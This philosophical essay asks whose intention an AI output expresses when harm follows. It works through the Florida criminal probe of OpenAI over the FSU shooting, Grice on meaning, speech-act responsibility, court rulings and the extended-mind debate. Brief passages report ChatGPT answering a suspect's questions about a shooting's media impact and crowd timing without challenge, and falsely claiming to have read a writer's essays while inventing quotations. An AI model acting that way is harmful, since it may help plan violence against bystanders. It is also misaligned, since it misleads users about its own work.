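# Whose Intentions Does an AI-Assisted Output Express When Harm Results?

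## What is being asked when we ask whose intention an output expresses?

An output is anything an AI model produces, whether text, an image, code, or an action taken through a tool. A developer trains the model, a user gives it an instruction, and the model's own processing turns that instruction into a result. A deployer, the company that offers the model in a product, often shapes the output too, though the deployer and developer are frequently the same company. When an output contributes to harming someone, both ordinary blame and criminal law depend heavily on what somebody intended, and it is far from obvious which of these parties' intentions, if any, the output expresses.

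Prosecutors in Florida faced this question after a gunman opened fire at Florida State University in Tallahassee on April 17, 2025, killing two people and wounding six (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). The accused was a 20-year-old student there. He has pleaded not guilty (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*), and his trial is now set for June 8, 2027 (WTXL, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*). No court has yet established what he did or what he intended.

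The Florida Phoenix, a news outlet, obtained from the local prosecutor more than 13,000 messages from his conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. On the day of the shooting he reportedly asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university, how many victims it takes to draw media attention, and when the student union was busiest. He also asked about guns. ChatGPT answered mostly in the flat tone of a reference work, saying that such a shooting would almost certainly make national news and telling him when the building was busiest. According to the Phoenix, ChatGPT never challenged the context of the gun questions, although one reply ended by asking what he was planning and offering a recommendation to suit.

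On April 21, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). At a press conference that day, covered in Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026), he explained that Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as if that person had committed it. He said a person in the chatbot's place would therefore face a charge as a principal to first-degree murder. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was responsible. Its spokesperson said in NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* that the chatbot had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged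 anything illegal.

Uthmeier's conditional, "if ChatGPT were a person", assumes the very thing in dispute, because it settles nothing until someone says which person. Under Florida's standard jury instruction on principals, which appears in the Florida First District Court of Appeal's *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes v. State of Florida* (2013), a helper is a principal only if the helper had a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and did or said something that was intended to incite, encourage, assist or advise the crime, and that had that effect. A librarian answering questions through a chat window might type much the same replies as ChatGPT. She might grow suspicious as the questions piled up, but suspecting a crime is different from wanting it to happen. A friend who knew of the plan and wanted it to succeed could type the same replies, and he would be a principal.

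OpenAI's answer also has a gap. The instruction covers "assist" and "advise" as well as "encourage", and a fact from a public source can assist a crime. The replies would fall outside the rule if no conscious intent lay behind them, but showing that requires knowing whose intent to look for.

Lawyers and computer scientists had run into the same difficulty three years earlier. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) records a suggestion to borrow the rule that makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongs, treating the AI system as the employee and the user as the employer. Under that rule the employer is liable whatever he intended, but another participant pointed out that intent still matters, because in many cases the employee's intentions determine whether there was a wrong for the employer to answer for.

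### How an output comes about

A chatbot produces text one word or part of a word at a time. The text depends on a series of choices that different people make at different times.

1. The developer picks a training objective, a mathematical function that scores the model during training. In the first and largest phase of training a language model, the score measures how well the model predicts the next piece of a text.
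2. The developer also picks the training data, much of it copied from the web. It decides what goes in, but other people wrote the material, for purposes of their own.
3. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller and more carefully selected examples, and usually on scores from human or automated graders, so that it holds a conversation, follows instructions and declines some requests. A second company may take a released model and do more of the same.
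4. The deployer writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that precedes every conversation and that the user normally does not see. It may also install filters on what goes in and what comes out.
5. The user writes a prompt. Earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's earlier replies, count as part of the input.
6. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is sampling. The deployer can set how much room chance has, but nobody picks the result of the draw.

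On the first step, Cooper and colleagues distinguish the "objective", which is the function engineers use to score the model, from the "goal", which is the behaviour the developer hopes for and which nobody can write down directly in mathematics. A sentence like "the model's objective is to predict text" therefore describes how engineers scored the model, and leaves open whether the model wants anything.

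Neither the user nor the developer chose the exact sentence that appears on the screen. A person typing their own message chooses every word, as does a ghostwriter working on someone else's behalf. With an AI model, the user chose the question, and the developer chose, months earlier and for hundreds of millions of users, what kinds of answer the model would tend to give. The model then produced the particular sentence through computation and random sampling. That computation may amount to a choice, which would make the model a party with intentions too, but this claim needs a separate argument.

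### Acting under a description

Intention is a commitment to an end or a means, and it explains why an agent acts as it does. Commitment distinguishes intention from desire, since someone can want another slice of cake all afternoon without intending to eat it.

*Intention* (Thompson, 1998) retells an example from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that shows the difference between intending a thing and merely believing it. A shopper goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows, writing down what goes into the basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list. An intention resembles the shopper's list, because the shopper corrects the basket when the two don't match.

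The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the word "intention": for what someone intends to do later, for the further aim with which someone acts, and for doing something intentionally. Most philosophers of action now treat intention as a mental state and explain the other uses in terms of it. Anscombe's followers disagree and hold that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it. Both camps can accept Anscombe's most important point for AI outputs.

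Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, held that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* gives the example of a baseball player who intentionally throws a ball and breaks a window with the same throw, but does not break the window intentionally. In Anscombe's own example, a man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house, and somebody else has poisoned the source. In one action, the man is moving his arm, working a pump, filling the cistern and poisoning the household. He acts intentionally under the descriptions for which he can answer the question "Why?". He can say that he is moving his arm to work the pump, and working the pump to fill the cistern. But if he doesn't know about the poison and is asked why he is poisoning the household, he can only reply that he didn't know he was.

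Thompson adds that these questions go from means to end, the reverse of the order in which the agent reasoned in deciding what to do. This makes them useful to an investigator, who starts from the act and has to work back to the plan.

The reply in the Florida conversations about the student union's busiest time fits several descriptions. It is a likely continuation of a text, an answer to a student's question, a fact about a building and, if the prosecution is right about the accused, help towards murder. A company can intend its product to answer students' questions about buildings without knowing that one answer in many millions also fits the last description. As with the pumping, we can't say whether the output was intentional without naming a person and a description.

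A person can foresee a harm without wanting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a variation of the pump case in which the man works for pay, learns that the water is poisoned, and keeps pumping. He does not want to hurt anybody, and he would collect the same wages even if the household survived. The encyclopedia concludes that he poisons them intentionally although he does not intend the harm. Philosophers dispute whether the word "intentionally" applies in such cases.

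Lawyers avoid this quarrel by distinguishing direct from oblique intent. A person has direct intent if he acts in order to bring a result about, as an end or as a means to one. He has oblique intent if he is nearly certain that the result will follow from his act but doesn't aim at it. Whoever poisoned the source has direct intent, even if he wants only an inheritance and the deaths are his means of getting it. The paid pumper has oblique intent. A rough test is to imagine that the harm doesn't happen and ask whether the person's plan has therefore failed. If nobody died, the poisoner's plan would have failed but the paid pumper's would not. A man who pumps without knowing about the poison has neither kind of intent, although his physical actions are the same.

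### Four grades of fault

People can be blamed for harm they did not intend. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, distinguishes four grades of fault. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England 2022) counts twenty-five US states whose provisions on fault show the Code's influence.

Suppose a man fells a tree in his garden and it flattens his neighbour's greenhouse. He acts purposely if his conscious aim was to destroy the greenhouse. He acts knowingly if he only wanted more light on his lawn but was aware that the tree was practically certain to hit the greenhouse. He acts recklessly if he saw the tree leaning that way and understood that there was a substantial and unjustified risk, but felled it without a guide rope anyway. He acts negligently if he was unaware of the risk because he never looked which way the tree leaned,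 although any reasonable person would have. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross lapse, not just a small misjudgement. If the trunk snapped because of rot that no inspection would have found, he is not at fault in any of these four ways, even though the damage is the same.

The Code defines "intentionally" as "purposely". Direct intent therefore corresponds to purpose, and oblique intent to knowledge, the next grade down. Where a statute names no grade, recklessness is enough for guilt but negligence is not. The Code's definition of "person" includes corporations where relevant, so a company can be at fault under these rules, as an individual can.

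Two of Uthmeier's statements concern very different grades. His remark about charging the chatbot with murder concerns a principal, who must consciously intend that the crime happen. When discussing OpenAI's staff, he told reporters that his office would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", according to NPR. "Knew" refers to knowledge, and "should have" to negligence. An investigation might well find both without finding the intent that the jury instruction on principals requires. Those findings could support some other charge or a civil claim, but that case would not be about the intention behind ChatGPT's replies.

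### Three questions in one

"Whose intention does the output express?" can mean at least three things. It can be a question about who, if anyone, is saying something with these words, whose plan the output helps carry out, or who is to blame.

People in the Florida dispute move from one question to another without much notice. The attorney general begins with the words, imagines a human speaker for them, and arrives at guilt. Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist interviewed for WUFT's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026), begins with the plan. She would not hold the software responsible for a user's crime, just as she would not hold a carmaker responsible when a driver commits manslaughter. Her comparison assumes that whoever has the plan bears all the blame. That is not true even of cars, because a carmaker that knowingly sells faulty brakes bears some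 of the blame for the crashes, whatever the driver intended.

The local prosecutor, Jack Campbell, made the narrower remark, in WTXL's *ChatGPT records give insight into mind of alleged gunman*, that records of a person's exchanges with a chatbot often show what that person was doing and thinking. That is plausible for the questions, which the user wrote, but much less so for the answers, which he did not write and could not fully predict. Even when an answer fits his plan, a jury may learn nothing about his mind from it except that he read it.

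An invented case shows that the three questions can have different answers. A pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website. A customer with a headache asks how many tablets she may take in a day, and the reply gives twice the safe dose. She takes the tablets and falls ill. The error comes from a dosage table that the pharmacy bought in good faith from a supplier, which had received complaints about that figure but kept selling the table. If the words are anyone's advice, they are the pharmacy's, since the reply appeared under its name and she relied on it for that reason. The answer served her own plan, which was to get rid of her headache. Most of the blame belongs to the supplier, who took no part in the conversation and, like everyone else involved, did not intend to harm her.

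The case also shows how little it proves to find an intention somewhere in an output's history. An intention can cause an output that does not express it. Imagine a woman who wants a cheerful farewell card for a colleague and tells a chatbot that he "is leaving us on Friday". Back comes a letter of condolence to his family. Her intention caused the letter, in the sense that without it there would have been no request and no letter, but the letter does not express what she intended. (If she finds it funny and sends it, that is a new intention.)

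Events can also match a person's intention exactly without the person having carried it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to skip breakfast and then skips it because he forgets about it. So neither a causal link nor a match is enough by itself. An output expresses a person's intention when it fits a description under which that person was committed to producing it, and when that commitment guided how it was produced. Philosophers have long disputed whether such guidance is a kind of causation, and Anscombe held that it is not.

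Helping to cause an output is not enough to express an intention through it. OpenAI's decision to build a chatbot that answers factual questions is one cause of every answer ChatGPT gives, including those of April 17, 2025, but so are the intentions of everyone whose writing went into the training data. If causing an output were enough, a university employee who once posted the student union's opening hours on a website might share the intention behind the reply, which is implausible.

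## Whose meaning do the words carry?

Suppose Carol is angry about her leaking roof. She asks a chatbot to write a hard-hitting post about her roofer for the neighbourhood's web page. The draft includes the sentence "He took deposits from two pensioners on Elm Road and never came back." Carol never mentioned any pensioners, and these two don't exist. The model made them up because they suit the kind of complaint she asked for. She posts the draft under her own name, and the roofer loses three jobs within a week. Someone appears to have accused him of stealing from old people. It could be Carol, the model or the company that runs the chatbot, or possibly none of them.

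### What it takes to mean something

Philosophers usually start from an account of meaning by Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language. In *Meaning* (1957), Grice distinguished telling people something from merely getting them to think it. If a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near a murder scene so that a detective will suspect its owner, he intends to produce a belief, but he hasn't told the detective anything, because telling requires being open about that intention. On Grice's account, a person means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect.

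Carol fits this description when she posts. She wants her neighbours to believe that the roofer took the money and to see that she is telling them so. She also relies on their seeing this, because their only reason to believe the story is that one of his customers is telling it. The company doesn't fit, since nobody there has heard of the roofer. The model would fit only if it had intentions about what Carol's neighbours come to believe and why, and philosophers dispute whether models have intentions at all. If they have none, then before Carol posted the draft, nobody had used that sentence to mean that the roofer was a thief.

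Grice noticed something similar in traffic lights. He thought that "x meant something" was roughly equivalent to "somebody meant something by x". But although a light's change to red means that the traffic is to stop, it sounds unnatural to say that the local authority meant this by the change. He concluded only that there still seemed to be some reference to somebody's intentions. Those intentions are easy to find for traffic lights, because officials once decided that red would mean stop, but nobody made a comparable decision about pensioners on Elm Road.

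He also held that only a speaker's primary intention bears on what she means. Carol may want her neighbours to believe the story so that they stop hiring the roofer, but that second aim is not part of what her words mean. A neighbour who posted the same sentence as a well-meant warning would mean the same by it. In the Florida conversations, a question about when the student union is busiest means the same thing from any student, whatever he has in mind, so finding out what someone meant is a poor way to find out what he was planning.

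Images work differently from sentences. Grice compared showing a man a photograph of his wife with another man to drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would make the husband suspicious even if he found it by accident, so its effect hardly depends on his recognizing that someone wants to inform him. The drawing works only if he recognizes that intention. Grice denied that showing the photograph meant anything in the sense he was defining. A realistic AI-generated image of the roofer pocketing an old woman's cash, posted without comment, would do its damage in the same way as the photograph. Posting it would be closer to planting the handkerchief than to telling a lie, though the difference probably wouldn't matter to the roofer.

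### Words without a speaker

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that these outputs have no literal meaning. This implies that the sentence on Carol's screen meant nothing while it was there, which seems strange, since she could read it. They hold that a speaker's intentions fix what words mean on a given occasion, and that models lack these intentions. One example is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. When a person says this, the speaker's intention settles which reading is meant. When a model without intentions produces it, they argue, there is no fact about what it has said. They extend the argument to all words, because any string of letters could have belonged to another language and meant something else. They accept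 that readers can still get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the outputs.

The argument is strong for pronouns and much weaker for the rest of the language. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, replies that words get their meaning from a language that already exists, so a model can use them meaningfully even if it has no mental states. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, also think that words need little in order to have meaning, and they point out that complaints about chatbots depend on the output being meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT assured her that it was reading "every word" and then quoted lines she had never written. If the output had no meaning, nothing in it could be false. The roofer, too, has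 a grievance because of what the sentence means in English, whoever or whatever wrote it, but he can't learn from that meaning who accused him.

### Animator, author and principal

Part of the difficulty is that the word "speaker" covers several roles, which the sociologist Erving Goffman separated in *Forms of Talk* (1981). The animator produces the sounds or marks, the author selects the sentiments and the words, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. In ordinary conversation, one person fills all three roles. When a politician delivers a ghostwritten speech, the politician is the animator and principal, and the ghostwriter is the author.

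| Situation | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol complains to a neighbour in person | Carol | Carol | Carol |
| The draft is on Carol's screen | The model and the software that displays its text | Mostly the model | Nobody yet |
| Carol posts the draft | Carol | Mostly the model | Carol |
| A pharmacy's chatbot advises a customer | The model | Mostly the model, within the pharmacy's instructions | The pharmacy |

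Carol and the model share the author's role, since the hostility came from her and the model added the pensioners. The developer also has a share because it trained the model, but that share is usually remote. It is larger when a chatbot refuses a request in words the developer trained it to use, and in that case the developer is close to being the principal too.

People who send model-written text may not feel like its principals. In interviews for *Når ChatGPT tager ordet*, Larsen found that three people who drafted emails with ChatGPT came to feel detached from them because the language didn't match their own voice. They were right that the wording wasn't their own. But if one of those emails promised a report by Friday, the colleague who received it could still expect the report.

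### Can a machine assert anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether the draft on Carol's screen carries anyone's meaning yet. They argue mainly about assertion, which is presenting something as true in a way that lets others hold you to it.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current models don't make assertions. They say that an entity can assert something only if it produces outputs whose function is to describe things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model further trained for correctness may meet the first requirement, but it still fails the second.

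Williams and Bayne (2024) give the reasoning behind the second requirement in *Chatting with Bots*. Sanctioning works when people keep track of a speaker's credibility, when the speaker is sensitive to this, and when losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People can track its reliability and it responds to their complaints, but it still makes no assertions, because it has no interests that a loss of credibility could damage. They think chatbots are in the same position. Their argument doesn't depend on how capable models are, so the great improvement in models since they made it doesn't weaken it.

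Almotahari (2025) reaches a related conclusion in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* by considering respect. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listeners and so earn respect in return, but he thinks nobody owes a language model that respect.

A flat denial doesn't explain why talking to a chatbot is so much like talking to someone. Williams and Bayne point out that chatbots appear to switch between stating facts, asking questions and making up stories, and that people worry far less about a false sentence in a story than about one presented as fact. Chatbots also give reasons when challenged and retract what they can't support. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, answers that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the outputs have a meaning that they literally lack. Williams and Bayne reply that, on this view, pocket calculators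 would differ from chatbots only in being worse props for the game.

Other philosophers look for a person or company behind the machine. Philip Nickel proposed this in 2013, using the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's, and he is responsible for it. Nickel placed the ultimate responsibility for artificial speech with people or companies, "or with nobody at all".

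Green and Michel's *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022) explains how a company or public body could be committed to a sentence that nobody there has thought of. A state that taxes income at 6 per cent is already committed to demanding $3,000 from a woman who earned $50,000, even if no official knows she exists. A tax collector who writes to her puts that commitment into words. Green and Michel also imagine RobotCop, a police robot that patrols a motorway, questions speeding drivers and decides whether to fine or warn them. As long as it keeps to what the police department is committed to, its warnings are the department's warnings. For this, RobotCop needs only what they call objectives, internal representations of how the world is to be changed that guide what it does, and not conscious intentions. They think a simpler system that just posts letters to speeding drivers probably doesn't assert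 anything. The main attraction of this approach is that it identifies somebody who can pay compensation and change the machine.

It works less well for a general chatbot, as Williams and Bayne object, because there is often no clear principal. Ludwig's account of human spokespersons in *Proxy Assertion* helps explain why. On that account, a spokesperson's words count as her principal's only if the principal has authorised her to speak for him, and the audience understands the arrangement and knows that she has the role. A pharmacy that puts a chatbot on its website roughly meets these conditions. The developer of a general chatbot hasn't authorised it to accuse roofers on the company's behalf, and Carol doesn't read the draft as the company's opinion of the roofer.

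Butlin and Viebahn also object, and Williams and Bayne agree, that a proxy who reads from a script only passes on her principal's words, while one who chooses her own words is herself making assertions about what her principal thinks. To do that, she needs the capacities that the appeal to proxies was supposed to make unnecessary. Green and Michel could answer that objectives are enough, but they were describing machines that, as far as they knew, nobody had built.

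Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks proxies can't close the gap in any case, because the commitments people take on when they speak are directed and interpersonal, and can't simply move to a machine's owner. I find this less convincing for the pharmacy, because its customer presumably wants a business that will answer for the advice much more than an apology from its chatbot.

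The remaining possibility is that models make assertions of their own. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots make proto-assertions, which are something like assertions. A toddler makes one when she answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today, though she may not fully understand her words or know what her listener knows. Williams and Bayne's evidence comes partly from experiments on two LLaMA-family models, in which researchers found internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. By altering that activity, the researchers could make the models treat false statements as true.

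Green and Michel doubt that anything can be a speech act to some degree, since a person has either promised or not. I think the toddler is a good reply, because children must get from babbling to asserting somehow. But proto-assertion is little help to the roofer, because nobody would hold a toddler responsible for repeating a slander at nursery. People would want to know where she had heard it. Löhr goes further and finds that the chatbot seems to be responsible for its own speech. He admits that this leaves an awkward choice between denying that machines speak and stretching responsibility to cover them.

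### How a user makes the words her own

Carol's case can be decided without resolving this dispute because she posted the draft. Ratification means adopting an output as one's own after a model has produced it, and it takes several steps.

1. Carol reads the draft and understands it. She has to know that it accuses the roofer of taking pensioners' money. She doesn't have to know how the model arrived at the sentence, or whether it is true.
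2. She realises that readers will take the words as hers, since her name is above them.
3. She posts them, although she could have deleted them.
4. She doesn't distance herself from them. If she had written "look what this chatbot made up about my poor roofer", she would have been quoting. Goffman stresses how easily people voice words to which they don't commit themselves.

Carol is now the principal, and by Grice's standard she means what the sentence means. She formed the intention to accuse him of theft when she read and posted the draft, not when she requested it. If she knows that the pensioners are invented, she is lying. If she assumes that the chatbot found them in a news report, her accusation is honest but careless. Either way, it makes no difference that she didn't compose the sentence. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Without Writing*, compare users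 of language models to the senior author of a scientific paper, who can be an author without doing the writing.

Readers have a reason to care about this. According to the forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, they want anyone who asserts something in public to stake some reputation on it. Carol's neighbours believe her partly because she would look bad if the story were false.

Suppose that Carol pastes the draft onto the page without reading it. By Grice's standard she can't have meant that the roofer robbed two pensioners, because she doesn't know the sentence is there. She is like the man who pumps poisoned water without knowing about the poison. At most she means something general, such as "this is my complaint about my roofer". In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita overhears that "a bat is stuck in the window" and passes it on without knowing whether the speaker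 meant the animal or the sports equipment. Her report takes its meaning from that speaker's intention, which shows that people can sometimes say something specific without knowing what it is. Carol's words may have no such intention behind them, since it is doubtful that the model intended anything.

Yet it would be absurd if Carol could escape all commitment by not reading the post. Her neighbours can't see that she hasn't read it, and she invited them to rely on it by putting her name to it. American agency law deals with a similar problem when someone who doesn't know the facts approves what an agent did. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law, the approval doesn't bind people who were unaware that they lacked that knowledge. Carol knows she hasn't read the draft, so the same rule would commit her to the words even though she didn't mean them, much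 as people are bound by contracts they sign unread.

How much blame this brings should depend on how easily reading would have caught the error. *Technology-Mediated Communication As Co-Production Between Humans and Machines* (Ferreira, 2020) adopts the view that developers are responsible for an algorithm's errors unless users can see and correct them, in which case responsibility moves to the users. Carol was better placed than anyone else to catch the error, and could have done so in ten seconds. A clerk who forwards a 200-page report with one wrong figure deep in an appendix has a better excuse. When an AI agent publishes an attack by itself, there may be no human in Carol's position.

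### What courts have decided

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, nobody endorsed ChatGPT's words. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Riehl found out that the accusation was untrue and didn't publish the summary. If he had, he would have been an obvious person to sue. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a state court in Georgia ruled for the company.

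The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as a statement of actual fact, given the warnings he had seen. It also found no fault on OpenAI's part, judging the company's conduct and knowledge, not ChatGPT's. Walters had to show at least negligence and, as a public figure, "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Knowing that a chatbot sometimes makes things up was not enough. This is hard on people like Walters, because a company will almost never know about a particular false sentence before its chatbot produces it. But it leaves room for a different result if the chatbot keeps repeating the sentence after someone has told the company about it.

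Two days later, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, faced a different question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred her claims because the characters' replies were speech. Judge Conway was not prepared to hold that the replies were speech at that early stage because, in her view, the company hadn't adequately explained what made words strung together by a language model expressive. Most of the case went ahead, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the court had made a final ruling on the question.

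*Speech Certainty*, a 2025 Stanford Law Review article by the lawyers Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, gives a firmer answer. It argues that something is a person's speech only if that person knows what he is saying when he says it. The author of a traditional program can work out what it will display, but the developers of a machine-learning system can't be certain of its output. On this view, the output isn't their speech and the First Amendment doesn't protect it. The test explains why it is odd to call the Elm Road sentence the company's statement. It also gives a sensible result for Carol, who passes only if she reads the draft before posting it.

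But the test covers only speakers, and American law also protects listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda sent from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and didn't need to find that the foreign senders had any. Judge Conway likewise let Character Technologies invoke its users' right to receive speech, but this left open whether its chatbots' output was speech.

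*Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes two imaginary laws that help to show the appeal of the listeners' argument. One bans the sale of chatbots that fail safety tests, for instance by giving detailed instructions for building weapons, and the other targets political bias. Neither stops anyone from saying anything, but a government that decided which political answers people may get from a chatbot would look very much like a censor. I think the listeners' argument succeeds against Austin and Levy as a reason for protecting some outputs. But it doesn't show that a company means them, and a court could accept the whole argument without finding that the outputs have a speaker.

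Courts can also hold a company responsible for an output without finding that anyone meant it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts treat AI systems as agents without legal personality and attribute what the systems do to identifiable people and companies, through existing doctrines such as an employer's liability for an employee. They apply the proposal to recent wrongful-death claims. For legal rules that require intention, they offer factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under those rules. A court that applied these factors could hold a company responsible for a sentence that nobody meant by Grice's standard.

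## Can the model be part of the user's own mind?

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind when they play the right role in that person's thinking. If a chatbot can play that role, its output might be the user's own thought. The sentence about the pensioners might then be Carol's own, even though she and her chatbot look like two separate parties, and nobody would need to look for a second party behind it.

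### Otto's notebook

The philosopher Brie Gertler notes that Clark and Chalmers' argument has two parts, one about the process of thinking and a more contentious one about beliefs. They illustrate the first with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about a second. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers conclude that in those cases the turning on the screen is part of the player's thinking. Their reason, now known as the parity principle, is that if something in the world does a job that people would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of thinking.

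The argument about beliefs concerns Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, hears about it too, recalls the address and walks there. Inga presumably believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If they are right, as Clowes, Smart and Heersmink point out in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, an intruder who changed the entry to 43rd Street while Otto slept would have changed what Otto believes without touching him.

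Not every useful object qualifies. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's relation to his notebook, and chatbots share some of them.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | A general chatbot | An assistant with a long memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | He carries it everywhere and rarely acts without it when it is relevant | It is on the user's phone, but most people turn to it only for some questions | Someone who runs their work, shopping and letters through it meets this condition |
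| Easy access | He finds the entry without difficulty | Access is easy, though the answer can depend on how the user words the question | Access is easier still, because it can offer information before the user asks |
| Automatic trust | He accepts what he reads without checking it | Trust varies with the user and the topic | Trust is likelier, after months of useful answers |
| Past endorsement | He once consciously accepted the information, and it is there because he did | New text fails | Facts that the user told it pass, and new text fails |

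Clark and Chalmers thought in 1998 that the internet would fail several of these tests for almost everyone. Smartphones have since made availability and access much easier to achieve. Chalmers later wrote of his iPhone, "Parts of it have become parts of me" (quoted in *Where is my mind*, London Review of Books).

The condition of past endorsement is harder to meet. If Carol tells her assistant the roofer's phone number and asks for it a month later, the assistant works like Otto's notebook. But nobody had endorsed the sentence about the pensioners, because it didn't exist until the model produced it. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure this condition was necessary, since people can perhaps pick up beliefs without consciously accepting them. Dropping the condition, however, has a strange result when the assistant composes new text. Carol would have believed in the two pensioners before she read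 about them, simply because she trusts her assistant and it was going to tell her. And since chance plays a part in what a model writes, there might have been no fact about which false story she believed.

The Tetris argument suits generative AI better. Suppose Carol spends a whole evening on her complaint, writing a paragraph, asking for a sharper version, throwing half of it away, noticing from the rest what really angers her, and starting again. The model's text can be a step in working out what she thinks, even if she didn't already believe what it says, just as turning the shape is a step in working out where it goes. Clark took a similar view of generative AI in 2025, arguing that people have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools. He also wanted people to get better at judging when to trust the new tools. That is sensible, but a user who does so will meet the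 condition of automatic trust less often.

In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) propose the word "midtended" for cases between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend beyond the body. The word fits Carol's evening because she directed it without choosing every sentence.

Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, treats tools as part of a person's thinking to different degrees, rather than setting a threshold. The degree depends on factors such as how much information flows between person and tool, how long the pairing lasts, how personal the tool is and how much the person trusts it. Traffic signs in an unfamiliar city rank low on these scales, and a personalised map on a phone ranks higher. An assistant that has kept notes on its user for three years would probably rank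 higher still.

Clowes and colleagues observe that, if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, anyone who reads it is reading his mind. Likewise, prosecutors going through ChatGPT's replies in the Florida conversations would be reading the accused student's mind if the chatbot were part of it. The number of messages alone doesn't show that it was. A person can ask a librarian thousands of questions without the librarian becoming part of their mind, and someone who asks when a building is busiest normally doesn't yet have a belief about it.

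### Coupled to a mind, or part of one?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse being coupled to a mind with being part of it. When a violinist tunes her instrument to a tuning fork, what she hears and what she does affect each other, but the fork isn't part of her hearing. Likewise, Otto's constant interaction with his notebook doesn't by itself make the notebook part of his mind.

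Adams and Aizawa also think the notebook lacks non-derived content. Its ink means "53rd Street" only because people use those marks that way, whereas a memory, on their view, has its meaning without anyone having to interpret it. If a mental state must have non-derived content, a chatbot's words don't qualify any more than Otto's ink does, at least to the extent that they get their meaning from the language people already speak.

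Clark replies, in a passage Heersmink quotes, that coupling is supposed to make the notebook "a proper part of some cognitive routine", and that nobody claims the notebook itself thinks. No single brain cell believes anything about museums either. This answers the complaint that notebooks are the wrong sort of thing to have thoughts, but it doesn't explain which couplings create a proper part and which, as with a tuning fork, don't. The parity principle can't decide the matter, because a critic can reverse it and hold that whatever isn't thinking on a screen wouldn't be thinking inside the skull either. Choosing between the two versions already requires a view about whether minds can extend. In a doctoral thesis, O'Regan concludes that the requirement of non-derived content can't settle the dispute, and that the debate has stagnated.

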